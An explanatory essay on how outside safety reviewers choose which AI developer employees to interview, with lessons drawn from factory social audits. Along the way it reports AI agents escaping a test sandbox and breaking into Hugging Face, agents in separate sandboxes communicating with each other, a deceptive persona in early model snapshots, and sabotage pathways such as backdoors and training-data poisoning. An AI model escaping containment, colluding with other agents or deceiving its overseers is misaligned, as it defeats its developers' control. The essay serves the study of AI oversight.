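# How safety reviewers choose which AI developer employees to interview

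## Why safety reviewers interview AI developers' staff, and who can pick them

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, make claims about how safe those models are. A safety reviewer (also called an auditor, evaluator or assessor) is an outside person or body that checks such claims, and the developer is the company under review. Reviewers read the developer's documents, run their own tests on its models and interview its staff. A large developer employs thousands of people and a reviewer has time to interview only a few, so much of what the reviewer learns depends on who chooses the interviewees.

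### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a risk report, a developer explains what harm its models could do, how likely it thinks that harm is, and why. The two overlap a good deal, because a developer that reports a very low risk should justify that conclusion, and the justification is a safety case even if the developer doesn't call it one.

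Anthropic wrote a pilot report of this kind in summer 2025 on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic held that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It described nine pathways to disaster, such as a model planting backdoors in code or poisoning its successors' training data, and gave the factors that made each one unlikely. It also claimed more broadly that Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable across interactions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

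METR agreed with the conclusion, but thought Anthropic had been imprecise about which tasks the claim on hidden reasoning covered and might be overconfident about monitoring as a result. A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still find weaknesses in the argument for it. Finding them takes some knowledge of how the developer arrived at each claim.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen reviewing organisations worldwide. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, SecureBio, which evaluates what models can do in biology, and Transluce, which studies the quality of evaluations themselves. The consultancy Accenture joined them in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which of these organisations to let in, and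 experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* see this as a reason to doubt the reviewers' independence.

### What interviews add to documents and tests

A reviewer who only reads documents depends on what the developer chose to write. Developers often release a model with a system card, a report that includes test results, but NPR found that there can be little detail on how the developer got those results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that outsiders can rarely establish from public information the exact conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Longer documents can have the same problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has noted that his company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages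 and that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) takes this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily a complete one.

Testing the model directly makes a reviewer less dependent on the developer's written account, but only partly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. The figures in a risk report also mostly come from tests that the developer's staff built or chose. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone made, and the claim is only as sound as those evaluations.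 A reviewer could usually talk to the person who made them.

METR's review of the sabotage report illustrates the kinds of questions reviewers ask a developer's staff. METR had the unredacted report, an internal critique of it, and Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR expected to matter. It still had questions, and Anthropic's staff answered some in writing and some in calls. METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, the systems that watch a model's activity for signs of trouble. It also asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had seen in early snapshots of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it. A developer could leave such history out of a report on the finished model without writing anything false. Other questions covered how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective computing power between models, and how much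 pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning (a model under such pressure might learn to keep incriminating reasoning out of it). METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

Staff can answer questions like these because they did the work. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers have more context on their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders contribute independence, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective. Much of what staff know is never written down. People rarely write up an experiment they abandoned after two days, for example. An engineer may remember that the team rewrote a test after the first version gave an alarming result, and the only written record of a known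 hole in a safeguard may be an old chat thread.

Reviewers can recover some of this through written questions. METR had responses to more than two dozen for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But reviewers can only send questions they have already thought of, and the developer has time to agree on one answer before it replies. In conversation, people volunteer information they weren't asked for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

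An interview is still fairly weak evidence by itself. Employees misremember, they guess about work that isn't theirs, and many have a financial stake in their employer's reputation. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how far the auditor has to rely on the company's own statements, and what an employee says in an interview is arguably one more such statement. They nonetheless include staff interviews in the access that auditors should have, alongside model internals, training processes and governance records. Interviews are probably valuable mainly in combination with other evidence, and the reviewer has to find employees who know what happened. One might mention a discarded test, which lets the reviewer ask for the files, or two who have not compared notes might give matching accounts of the same event.

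### Which teams know what

Developers name and divide their teams differently, but the following groups matter in most reviews. The evaluations team builds and runs the tests whose scores appear in system cards and risk reports. Its members know which tests they threw away, how many tries the model got, and how much they trust the scores.

Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text, when the developer shapes its behaviour with further training, for instance by rewarding good answers. The people who do this see intermediate versions of the model that no outsider sees, and they have a sense of what the rewards may have taught it by accident. Their work partly overlaps with the evaluators' work. For example, OpenAI has a set of post-training alignment evaluations, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the reviewer's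 plan to find out how well these capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task).

Security staff protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and try to keep AI agents inside the systems they are allowed to use. They hear about break-ins, near misses, and approved exceptions to the rules. Safety researchers study how models could go wrong and design safeguards such as monitors. Some also challenge their own company's reasoning. For example, the internal critique that METR read came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

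Product teams turn the model into a product, so they know which safeguards run in it and which caused complaints. Managers decide whether a model is ready for release, so they can say what trade-offs they accepted and who objected, although they often know the technical work only through summaries.

A reviewer following up on METR's questions about the sabotage report would already have to talk to several of these groups. Safety researchers are the most likely to know how the monitors performed, and post-training staff would know about the odd persona and the pressure on the model's reasoning. Whoever ran the main training is probably the person to ask about the computing estimate. Management may know of a whistleblowing complaint, but so would the employee who made it, who could work anywhere in the company.

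### Four ways of picking interviewees

The arrangements for choosing whom a reviewer meets come down to roughly four:

- The developer names the interviewees. The result is a curated list, whatever the developer's reasons for its choices, which may be no worse than who was free that week.
- The developer clears some employees in advance and the reviewer picks among them. This is an approved list, or in news reports a whitelist.
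- The reviewer names anyone in the company and the developer may refuse. This can go under the name of reviewer's request.
- The reviewer may approach anyone, and anyone may approach the reviewer. This is open contact.

The methods differ most in what the reviewer can find out about the people they did not meet. With a curated list, the reviewer learns nothing about them, and the selection can skew the reviewer's overall impression even when every interviewee is honest. With an approved list, the reviewer has a real choice, but only among people the developer has approved, and may have no idea who was left out. When the reviewer requests a particular employee and the developer refuses, the reviewer knows who was held back and can ask why. However, the reviewer needs a name, or at least a job description, to make the request. With open contact, an employee who knows something can come forward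 even if the reviewer has never heard of them.

Developers have good reasons to limit open contact. Their staff know trade secrets, customers' data and details of safeguards that could help an attacker, and interviews take up working time. Someone who half understands another team's project can also mislead a reviewer badly. Open contact also creates bias, because people who come forward unasked tend to have a grievance or a strong opinion, so reviewers still need to seek out staff who don't come forward.

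Real arrangements don't always fit one category. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research in November 2026 started with an approved list, but OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that reviewers could ask for other people. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest so far to open contact. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on some subjects.

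A hypothetical developer states in its risk report that its monitor catches 96% of sabotage attempts by AI agents. The developer picks three interviewees: the head of evaluations, the researcher who designed the monitor, and a policy manager. They explain that the team planted 500 attempts in the agents' logs and that the monitor flagged 480. Their accounts are true and agree with one another and with the documents. The reviewer reports that the evidence supports the 96% figure.

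In a version of the same review with open contact, the reviewer meets the same three people and hears the same things. But an engineer in post-training who helped make the test also gets in touch to say that it began with 650 attempts. The team dropped 150 of them because it thought the labels were unreliable, and the monitor had caught only 60 of those. With them included, the monitor caught 540 of 650, or 83%. Then a security engineer mentions over lunch that the monitor was off for two weeks in spring on one internal cluster because it was slowing down a training run, and that nobody wrote this up. The team may have been right to drop the 150 attempts, but the reviewer can now ask to see them and the cluster's logs. A reviewer who worked only from the curated list would have had no reason to request either.

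All this became pressing in autumn 2026, when developers promised to take in embedded reviewers, who work inside the company for weeks or months. On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such reviewers "employee-like access" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same" (quoted in Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). An ordinary employee can ask almost any colleague a question, so the promise, taken literally, comes close to open contact. But on September 18, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what embedded reviewers should have access to.

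## What goes wrong when the developer picks the interviewees

If nobody has decided who chooses the interviewees, someone at the developer usually writes the list, because that person has the staff directory and everyone's calendars. Such a list can mislead a reviewer in several ways, most of which can happen without bad intent.

### Leaving out critics

A developer that wants a favourable review can leave out the employees most likely to criticise it. There is little public evidence that an AI developer has done this to a safety reviewer, though it would be hard to see from outside. Leaving critics out would be easy, because some of them say what they think in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes posts by three people who worked on safety at OpenAI in 2026. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and Mikita Balesni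 wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Jasmine Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, along with 1,385 others. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers.

If her guess is about right, five employees drawn at random would probably include no signatory. So a reviewer who meets five people and hears no such worries can't tell whether the developer removed the critics or they were left out by chance.

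A list of a developer's current staff also omits critics who have quit or been fired, whatever the reason. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit publicly in early September 2026 because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. About a month later, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, but they believe it fired them for their safety work.

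### Honest lists that still mislead

The more common case is probably a busy manager who asks who can explain the topic, who is free, and who wrote the document under review. These questions are sensible, but they bias the list. The manager nominates people who explain things well ahead of the engineer who ran the job but dislikes meetings. Employees handling an incident that week are left out because they aren't free. The people who wrote a risk report can defend every choice they made in it, but they may never have heard about a result that another team discarded before it reached them.

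In the terms for its 2026 pilot, OpenAI promised assessors "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It promised Apollo Research and Transluce "researchers who can provide context", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Most people drafting such an agreement would write something similar. But the employee who knows that an evaluation is misleading may well be someone on another team who tried to use its scores, and neither phrase obviously covers that person.

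A manager also can't nominate people for knowledge that the company hasn't recognised as important. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that a team at OpenAI noticed agents in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments) communicating with each other before the Hugging Face incident became public. The attack happened anyway, so either the observation wasn't passed on or nobody acted on it. If a reviewer had asked OpenAI in June for the people who knew most about containment, an honest manager could easily have sent the engineers who built the sandboxes and never thought of the team that saw the messages.

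In a similar case at Anthropic, METR's follow-up questions about the 2025 sabotage report helped the company notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how training might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anyone choosing interviewees on that subject before then would have relied on the same confused information.

In another case, the go-between did not seem to recognise the category of person requested. The New Yorker asked OpenAI to let it speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity. A representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing" (Tech Brew). This may have been a brush-off, since companies handle journalists warily, or it may have been sincere. Either way, a reviewer who depended on that representative for introductions would have met nobody working on existential safety.

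A developer acting in good faith is less likely to hide something on purpose, but its list of interviewees will still be biased because employees who are easy to nominate tend to have a particular view of the work.

### Managers and written procedures

A reviewer's request for interviews tends to reach a head of department, who answers it personally or sends a deputy, partly out of courtesy and partly because senior people have authority to speak for the company. They can describe the procedure as written, but the employees who work under it know how often it is followed.

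In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on preventing AI from disempowering or killing humanity. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's reporting, the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, and OpenAI later dissolved it. If a reviewer had asked about the team's resources while it still existed, an executive could have sincerely quoted the pledge, while a researcher waiting for an experiment to run would have given a very different answer.

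Managers can misinform reviewers without being dishonest. A manager who approved a rule that monitors must cover every internal cluster will say that they do, unless an engineer has reported an exception. Engineers are least likely to report exceptions that seem temporary or embarrassing.

### Why more interviews from the same list add little

Interviewing more people from a list that seems skewed helps much less than a reviewer might expect, partly because people on the same list have often prepared together. The preparation can be innocent. Staff may meet to discuss likely questions, or all reread the risk report the night before, so that nobody misstates a figure. OpenAI agreed to give Transluce its safety case documentation and access to researchers who can provide context. If those researchers refresh their memories from the same documentation, they will repeat the account that Transluce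 already has in writing.

In survey statistics, if *n* answers have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, six interviews are equivalent to 6 / 5, or 1.2, independent ones. Twenty are equivalent to only about 1.23, and no number of interviews can raise the figure past 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. These numbers only illustrate how quickly the value of another interview falls once people have agreed on an answer, because nobody can measure *r* for a real set of interviews and a reviewer is usually listening for facts instead of averaging scores.

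Interviewees can't report something that none of them knows, even if they have never compared notes. In the earlier example of the monitor with a claimed 96% catch rate, the developer could have offered ten more people from evaluations, policy and management, all of whom might have truthfully confirmed the figure. The interviews still couldn't have revealed the discarded attempts if nobody on the list knew about them. But with thirteen matching accounts instead of three, the reviewer would probably have written the conclusion with more confidence.

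A reviewer who relies on the developer's material can still criticise it. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR worked partly from non-public material that Anthropic had supplied, and still found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But many of its objections were to the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of results, which a careful reader can judge from the written material. That material would give a reviewer much less evidence of a discarded test or an unrecorded outage.

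### Interviewees who know who nominated them

When management chooses the interviewees, each of them knows that management will know who spoke to the reviewer. If the reviewer meets four people and then writes about an outage that isn't in any document, management has only four people to suspect. The safest course for all four is to answer questions accurately but volunteer nothing, and the reviewer can easily conclude that they had nothing more to tell.

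OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 gave its staff a reason to think about whether talking to outside reviewers could put their jobs at risk. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The three researchers wrote in a published letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). They also wrote that communications about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

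OpenAI disputes this account. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. The Free Press Journal points out that The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not connect the firings to Korbak's work with METR. In January, OpenAI also published its policy protecting employees who make protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026).

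Three OpenAI employees lost their jobs over how they handled sensitive information, and at least one of them says it was for talking to a reviewer. The claim that their colleagues are afraid comes from these three, who have a grievance. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's reasons either, because it has not said publicly what they did or what it would have allowed. For an employee with an interview next week, most of the problem is not knowing what they could be fired for saying. A disclosure policy is likely to help someone with a serious complaint, but it probably does less for someone wondering whether to mention that a test seemed a bit weak.

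Publication rules may make interviewees more cautious. According to thezvi, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. To get an attestation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and if there were only a few interviewees, a manager could often guess who said it.

Employees the reviewer chooses can hold back for the same reasons. But if the reviewer interviews many people, including some who turn out to know nothing useful, a remark is harder to trace to the person who made it. Employees chosen this way are also less likely to feel they are there to represent the company.

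### Coached and hand-picked workers in factory audits

Safety reviews of AI developers are too few and too recent to show how much any of this matters in practice. The closest large body of evidence comes from social audits of clothing factories, which brands and their suppliers pay for. An auditor visits a factory for a few days at most, reads its records, walks round and interviews workers about pay, hours and abuse.

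Clean Clothes Campaign's *Looking for a quick fix* (2005) covers about 40 factories in eight countries. The researchers drew on the accounts of 670 workers, according to the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS. They found that managers coached workers before interviews, and that auditors questioned some workers in front of management and never spoke to others. A worker at an Indian factory supplying European retailers said, "Whenever social auditors come to this factory, we are given holiday" (International Labor Rights Forum's *Social audits 'are failing to detect factory abuses'*).

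Clean Clothes Campaign also quotes interviews by a Chinese organisation in which managers at two factories said that Wal-Mart's inspectors stayed for about three hours, met three or four workers in the office reception room, and were generally easy to bluff. Workers clearly remembered investigators from H&M and New Look coming to their dormitories to interview them. Campaigners who had set out to criticise the audit system gathered all this testimony, and it does not establish how common each practice was. However, the workers were describing audits that they had been through or been kept away from.

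Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) covers the subject mainly from the auditors' side. Its researchers interviewed 20 current or former auditors, 23 representatives of suppliers and brands, and 46 garment workers in Myanmar and India, and analysed 50 audit reports provided by one European brand. Auditors said coaching was a common problem. One auditor, Hla Tun, said workers told him they did no overtime, so he had to ask instead whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday. A former brand representative said that when workers are interviewed at the factory, "their answers are all the same".

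Workers had reasons besides coaching to keep quiet. Some managers had told them that a bad audit would cost them their jobs, because brands would cancel orders. A worker who had been sexually harassed said that some colleagues wanted to tell the truth but did not want their courage to ruin other people's lives.

Human Rights Watch's *Social audit reforms and labor rights ruse* (2020) notes that social auditors usually interview workers at the workplace. In an earlier analysis of 50 audit reports from six large firms, the auditors had held every interview on site, where managers know who is speaking. These reports covered sexual harassment briefly or not at all (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How to fight sexual harassment at work*). Only 10% of the 250 brands in a 2020 survey said their audits included interviews away from the factory.

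In Bangladesh, 30% of workers surveyed by ELEVATE, an auditing firm, had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Over the same period, its audits reported inhumane treatment, a wider category that includes harassment, at a rate of 0.18%. In India, 28% of surveyed workers reported experiencing harassment, while 0.8% of audits detected inhumane treatment. Human Rights Watch cites these numbers as evidence that audits miss abuse, and they surely do. But the survey figures count workers, while the audit figures count cases or whole audits, so their ratio means little. Shame and lack of time could also account for much of the gap, whoever chose the interviewees.

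Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* has a better comparison because it sets audits beside independent investigations of the same workplaces. It relies heavily on investigators who met workers off site and took no money from suppliers or brands. In one Thai case, workers gave journalists a starkly different account from the one auditors had documented. Since the study covers only places that an independent body had already investigated, it can't show how often ordinary audits fail.

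Academic studies have much larger samples but bear less directly on who picks the interviewees. Human Rights Watch describes an analysis of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, in which auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Another study, of 21,041 audit reports from 2011 to 2017, found few reported cases of forced labour, discrimination or harassment, and suggested that audits lasting a few days may be too short to detect them. The Cornell professor Sarosh Kuruvilla analysed more than 40,000 reports and found that almost a third of the audits were falsified, according to ICIJ's *Audits aimed at flagging labor abuses are designed to fail, investigation finds*. The result on payment is the most relevant here because auditors found fewer violations when the audited company had more control, although factories that pay for their own audits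 may also differ in other ways.

AI engineers are in a much stronger position than garment workers because they are well paid and can usually find another job. Also, none of this evidence concerns an AI developer coaching its staff to lie. The rates of coaching and fraud in factories are therefore a poor guide to the rates at Anthropic or OpenAI. The factory evidence is more useful as a warning about method, since auditors who interviewed workers under conditions set by the employer often missed what the same workforce would tell someone else.

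### The case for letting the developer nominate

The best argument for nomination is that the developer knows who has the answer. Perhaps three employees can explain how a developer estimated the computing power behind a model, and the developer could name them in a minute. Reviewers have very little time. A team from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident and published its account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The team initially got two days at OpenAI's offices, and two further invitations brought the total to six (Mother Jones). Such a team could lose a whole day interviewing people with promising job titles who know nothing about the matter, or who guess.

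Nominees can also be frank. Korbak, the team's contact at OpenAI, was a public critic of the company. METR found weaknesses in the sabotage report after what it calls "interviews with key employees" at Anthropic.

These are good reasons for developers to suggest names, but they don't justify limiting reviewers to those names, as OpenAI's approved list does. Suggestions save time by telling the reviewer whom to interview, such as the engineer who built the monitor. Forbidding interviews with that engineer's colleagues doesn't make the engineer any easier to find. If the suggestions are good, a reviewer with six days will mostly follow them without being required to.

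A developer can reasonably worry that reviewers with a free choice of interviewees would waste its employees' time and their own. A limit on total interview hours would address this and still let reviewers decide how to use those hours. Secrecy is a more serious reason for restrictions than efficiency, but it applies to some subjects much more than others.

The developer's advantage in knowing whom to interview also depends on the question. It can say who calculated a figure in the risk report, but it is much less reliable at identifying who knows about unrecorded problems, because it may not know about them itself or may prefer not to send the employee who does. A reviewer who only wants to check stated claims could do much of that by interviewing the developer's nominees, but one looking for omissions needs to meet people the developer did not nominate.

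The developer's suggestions still steer a reviewer who is short of time, since accepting a name is easier than finding one. The reviewer can partly correct for this by writing down which roles it wants to hear from before it sees the suggestions, and by keeping some interviews for people who appear only on its own list.

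## Agreeing the right to choose: access terms in reviews of AI developers

A reviewer can reserve some interviews for people it chooses only if the developer agrees, and the best time to get that agreement is before the work starts. Once reviewers are on site, they have signed confidentiality terms and have a report to finish, while the developer still controls the building and the staff directory. Even a public promise of wide access doesn't settle the details. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements to their access. thezvi quotes him as asking his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Sam Altman had already promised employee-like access by then.

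### Reviews before the embedded pilots

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report drew on interviews with "key employees", but METR does not state who chose them. Anthropic may have put them forward, or METR may have asked for them after reading the unredacted report.

The August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a different weakness, because its length depended on OpenAI's invitations. Mother Jones doesn't say who chose the staff the three investigators met during their three visits, which totaled six days. But a right to choose interviewees is worth little if a team hears late on its last day about an engineer it ought to meet and has no right to come back.

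The investigators also had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An employee who knows which logs matter could save such a team a lot of time, so short reviews probably need good access to staff more than long ones do.

Neither review came with a published contract. The closest published terms from before the embedded pilots are in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts require testers to keep confidential anything they learn about OpenAI's business, technology or research while doing the work, and to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

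OpenAI wrote these terms for organisations that test a model before its release. They are fairly ordinary for that purpose but would be severe for a reviewer who interviews staff. Everything an employee said would be confidential. The rules on whom the reviewer could meet would be confidential too, because the excerpts define "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. OpenAI could let a reviewer publish a favourable conclusion without letting them disclose that OpenAI had picked every interviewee. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, but by then few people would still care about the model.

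### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members nearly the same access as an employee and encouraged its employees to share information with them, except on certain subjects.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four reviewers: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work. Sydney Von Arx told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the four "seem to really be allowed to talk to employees". OpenAI's descriptions of the pilots, as thezvi quotes them, support this. They list researchers among the resources for Apollo and Transluce, while the resources listed for METR are saved versions of a model from one large training run, records of what the model did, and monitoring records. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's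 own researchers, so its team presumably talks to some of them, but more as a contractor would.

OpenAI also says that reviewers in general can talk to staff when an evaluation requires it, so METR may be able to request some discussions. But Anthropic has broadly invited METR to talk to its staff, while OpenAI has made no specific invitation. METR had proposed to OpenAI a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including past incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

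The table compares the three arrangements that say most about contact with staff. "Unclear" means that the public accounts don't settle the point.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names interviewees | METR, among staff in general | OpenAI; Apollo may propose others | Unclear; OpenAI promises "researchers who can provide context" |
| Who can refuse | Anthropic, for some subjects | OpenAI | OpenAI, for any access beyond the agreed terms |
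| Whether staff may make the first approach | Yes, and Anthropic encourages it | Only approved staff; otherwise Apollo must involve OpenAI first | Unclear |
| What the reviewer may publish from a conversation | Unclear | What OpenAI attests to, or what Apollo establishes independently | Unclear for conversations; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
| Where disputes go | Unclear | OpenAI has a dispute process, probably the same as for Transluce | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |

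### How the approved list works in Apollo's pilot

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to and that Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News describes this promise as covering information. Extending it to employees would be just as useful, since a developer could otherwise give Apollo every file about a training run but refuse to let it interview the engineer who had doubts about the run.

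Whether the list of approved researchers is a serious handicap depends on which of the four claims Apollo is checking. One claim is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on it. The people who know about that are mostly the ones who ran the training, and OpenAI can easily identify them. Another claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Any employee who uses OpenAI's models at work, whether in research, security or finance, might have seen something odd, so OpenAI probably couldn't write a list that covers this claim even if it tried honestly. The access OpenAI has described is for the first of two stages, so Apollo may get a wider choice later.

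The rule on first approaches is likely to matter more than any refusal. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. The security engineer in the earlier example, who knew that a monitor had been off for two weeks, could tell Apollo only that there was something to discuss. Apollo would then tell OpenAI, which might well clear the conversation but would know that the engineer had gone to a reviewer unprompted. Most engineers can work this out beforehand, and the cautious ones won't make contact. Apollo would never learn of them, and they wouldn't appear in a count of the requests that OpenAI refused, which could be zero.

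The rule has some benefit for employees. Staff have their own confidentiality duties and may unknowingly breach them by talking to a reviewer without clearance. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October over how they handled sensitive information, so explicit permission is worth having. But OpenAI could give that permission to everyone at once, for a stated range of subjects, and the engineer wouldn't have to identify themselves to get it.

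Apollo Research had asked for more access than the pilot gave. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, argued for employee-equivalent access, partly because many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model as much as on the model itself. Its examples were whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Staff often know more about both than any document records. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step toward broader rights, and it may have judged that four months of limited access was better than none.

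### Does Transluce meet only approved staff?

Mother Jones reports that Transluce, too, "can only access models, safety documentation, and researchers pre-approved by OpenAI". Transluce's own announcement doesn't confirm the restriction on researchers. In it, Transluce lists the models, evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents that it will see, but doesn't mention which OpenAI staff it may meet. The approval rule that Transluce does describe applies to its own employees. It says that OpenAI must approve those who will work on site and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

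Mother Jones may still be right. OpenAI has promised to provide "researchers who can provide context", which sounds as if OpenAI will pick them, and Transluce says that OpenAI decides on any request for more access than the terms give. So a Transluce reviewer who wants to meet somebody new probably needs OpenAI's consent. But there is no published evidence of a list like Apollo's, or of a duty to report an employee who gets in touch. Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It also says that it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so its final report should settle the question.

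### What a reviewer may publish from a conversation

An attestation is a formal statement by the company that something is true. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that the team changed a training reward after a model began hiding its errors. Apollo can't publish this on the researcher's word alone. If Apollo finds the change in the training records, it can publish the finding as its own. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the change. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

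Such a rule is reasonable because a wrong remark in a published safety review could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. An attestation is also better evidence than a remark, because the company has put its name to it and will find it hard to retract. OpenAI describes the process to NPR as a way for reviewers to get statements about things they have learned informally. The rule probably improves the report when it covers facts that OpenAI doesn't mind confirming.

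Attestation works badly for facts that nobody wrote down and that OpenAI would rather not confirm. Apollo could check the story of the monitor outage against the cluster's logs, but its access covers only agreed claims, certain models and certain periods. If the logs fall outside those limits, Apollo depends on OpenAI's attestation. OpenAI has agreed not to ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but the terms that thezvi quotes include no similar commitment about declining to attest. They also don't make clear how much Apollo could reveal about a statement that OpenAI declined to confirm. A report that said only that OpenAI had declined to attest to one statement about monitoring would tell a reader very little.

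The rule also works badly for opinions. If four of the six researchers whom Apollo meets privately distrust an evaluation, the company is unlikely to attest to that, and Apollo can't establish it independently except by asking them again. Apollo could run its own tests of the evaluation and publish those. The interviews would then have helped Apollo decide what to examine, but readers wouldn't learn that people inside the company already had doubts.

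Transluce doesn't mention attestation, but the attestation rule may well apply to it too, since OpenAI lists "Employee discussions and attestation" among its protocols for embedded assessments in general. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

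Transluce has a right that partly makes up for this. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An employee's remark about an unreleased model could reach people with authority over the company even if the public never saw it. That only helps if the committee acts, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has.

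### Where disputes go

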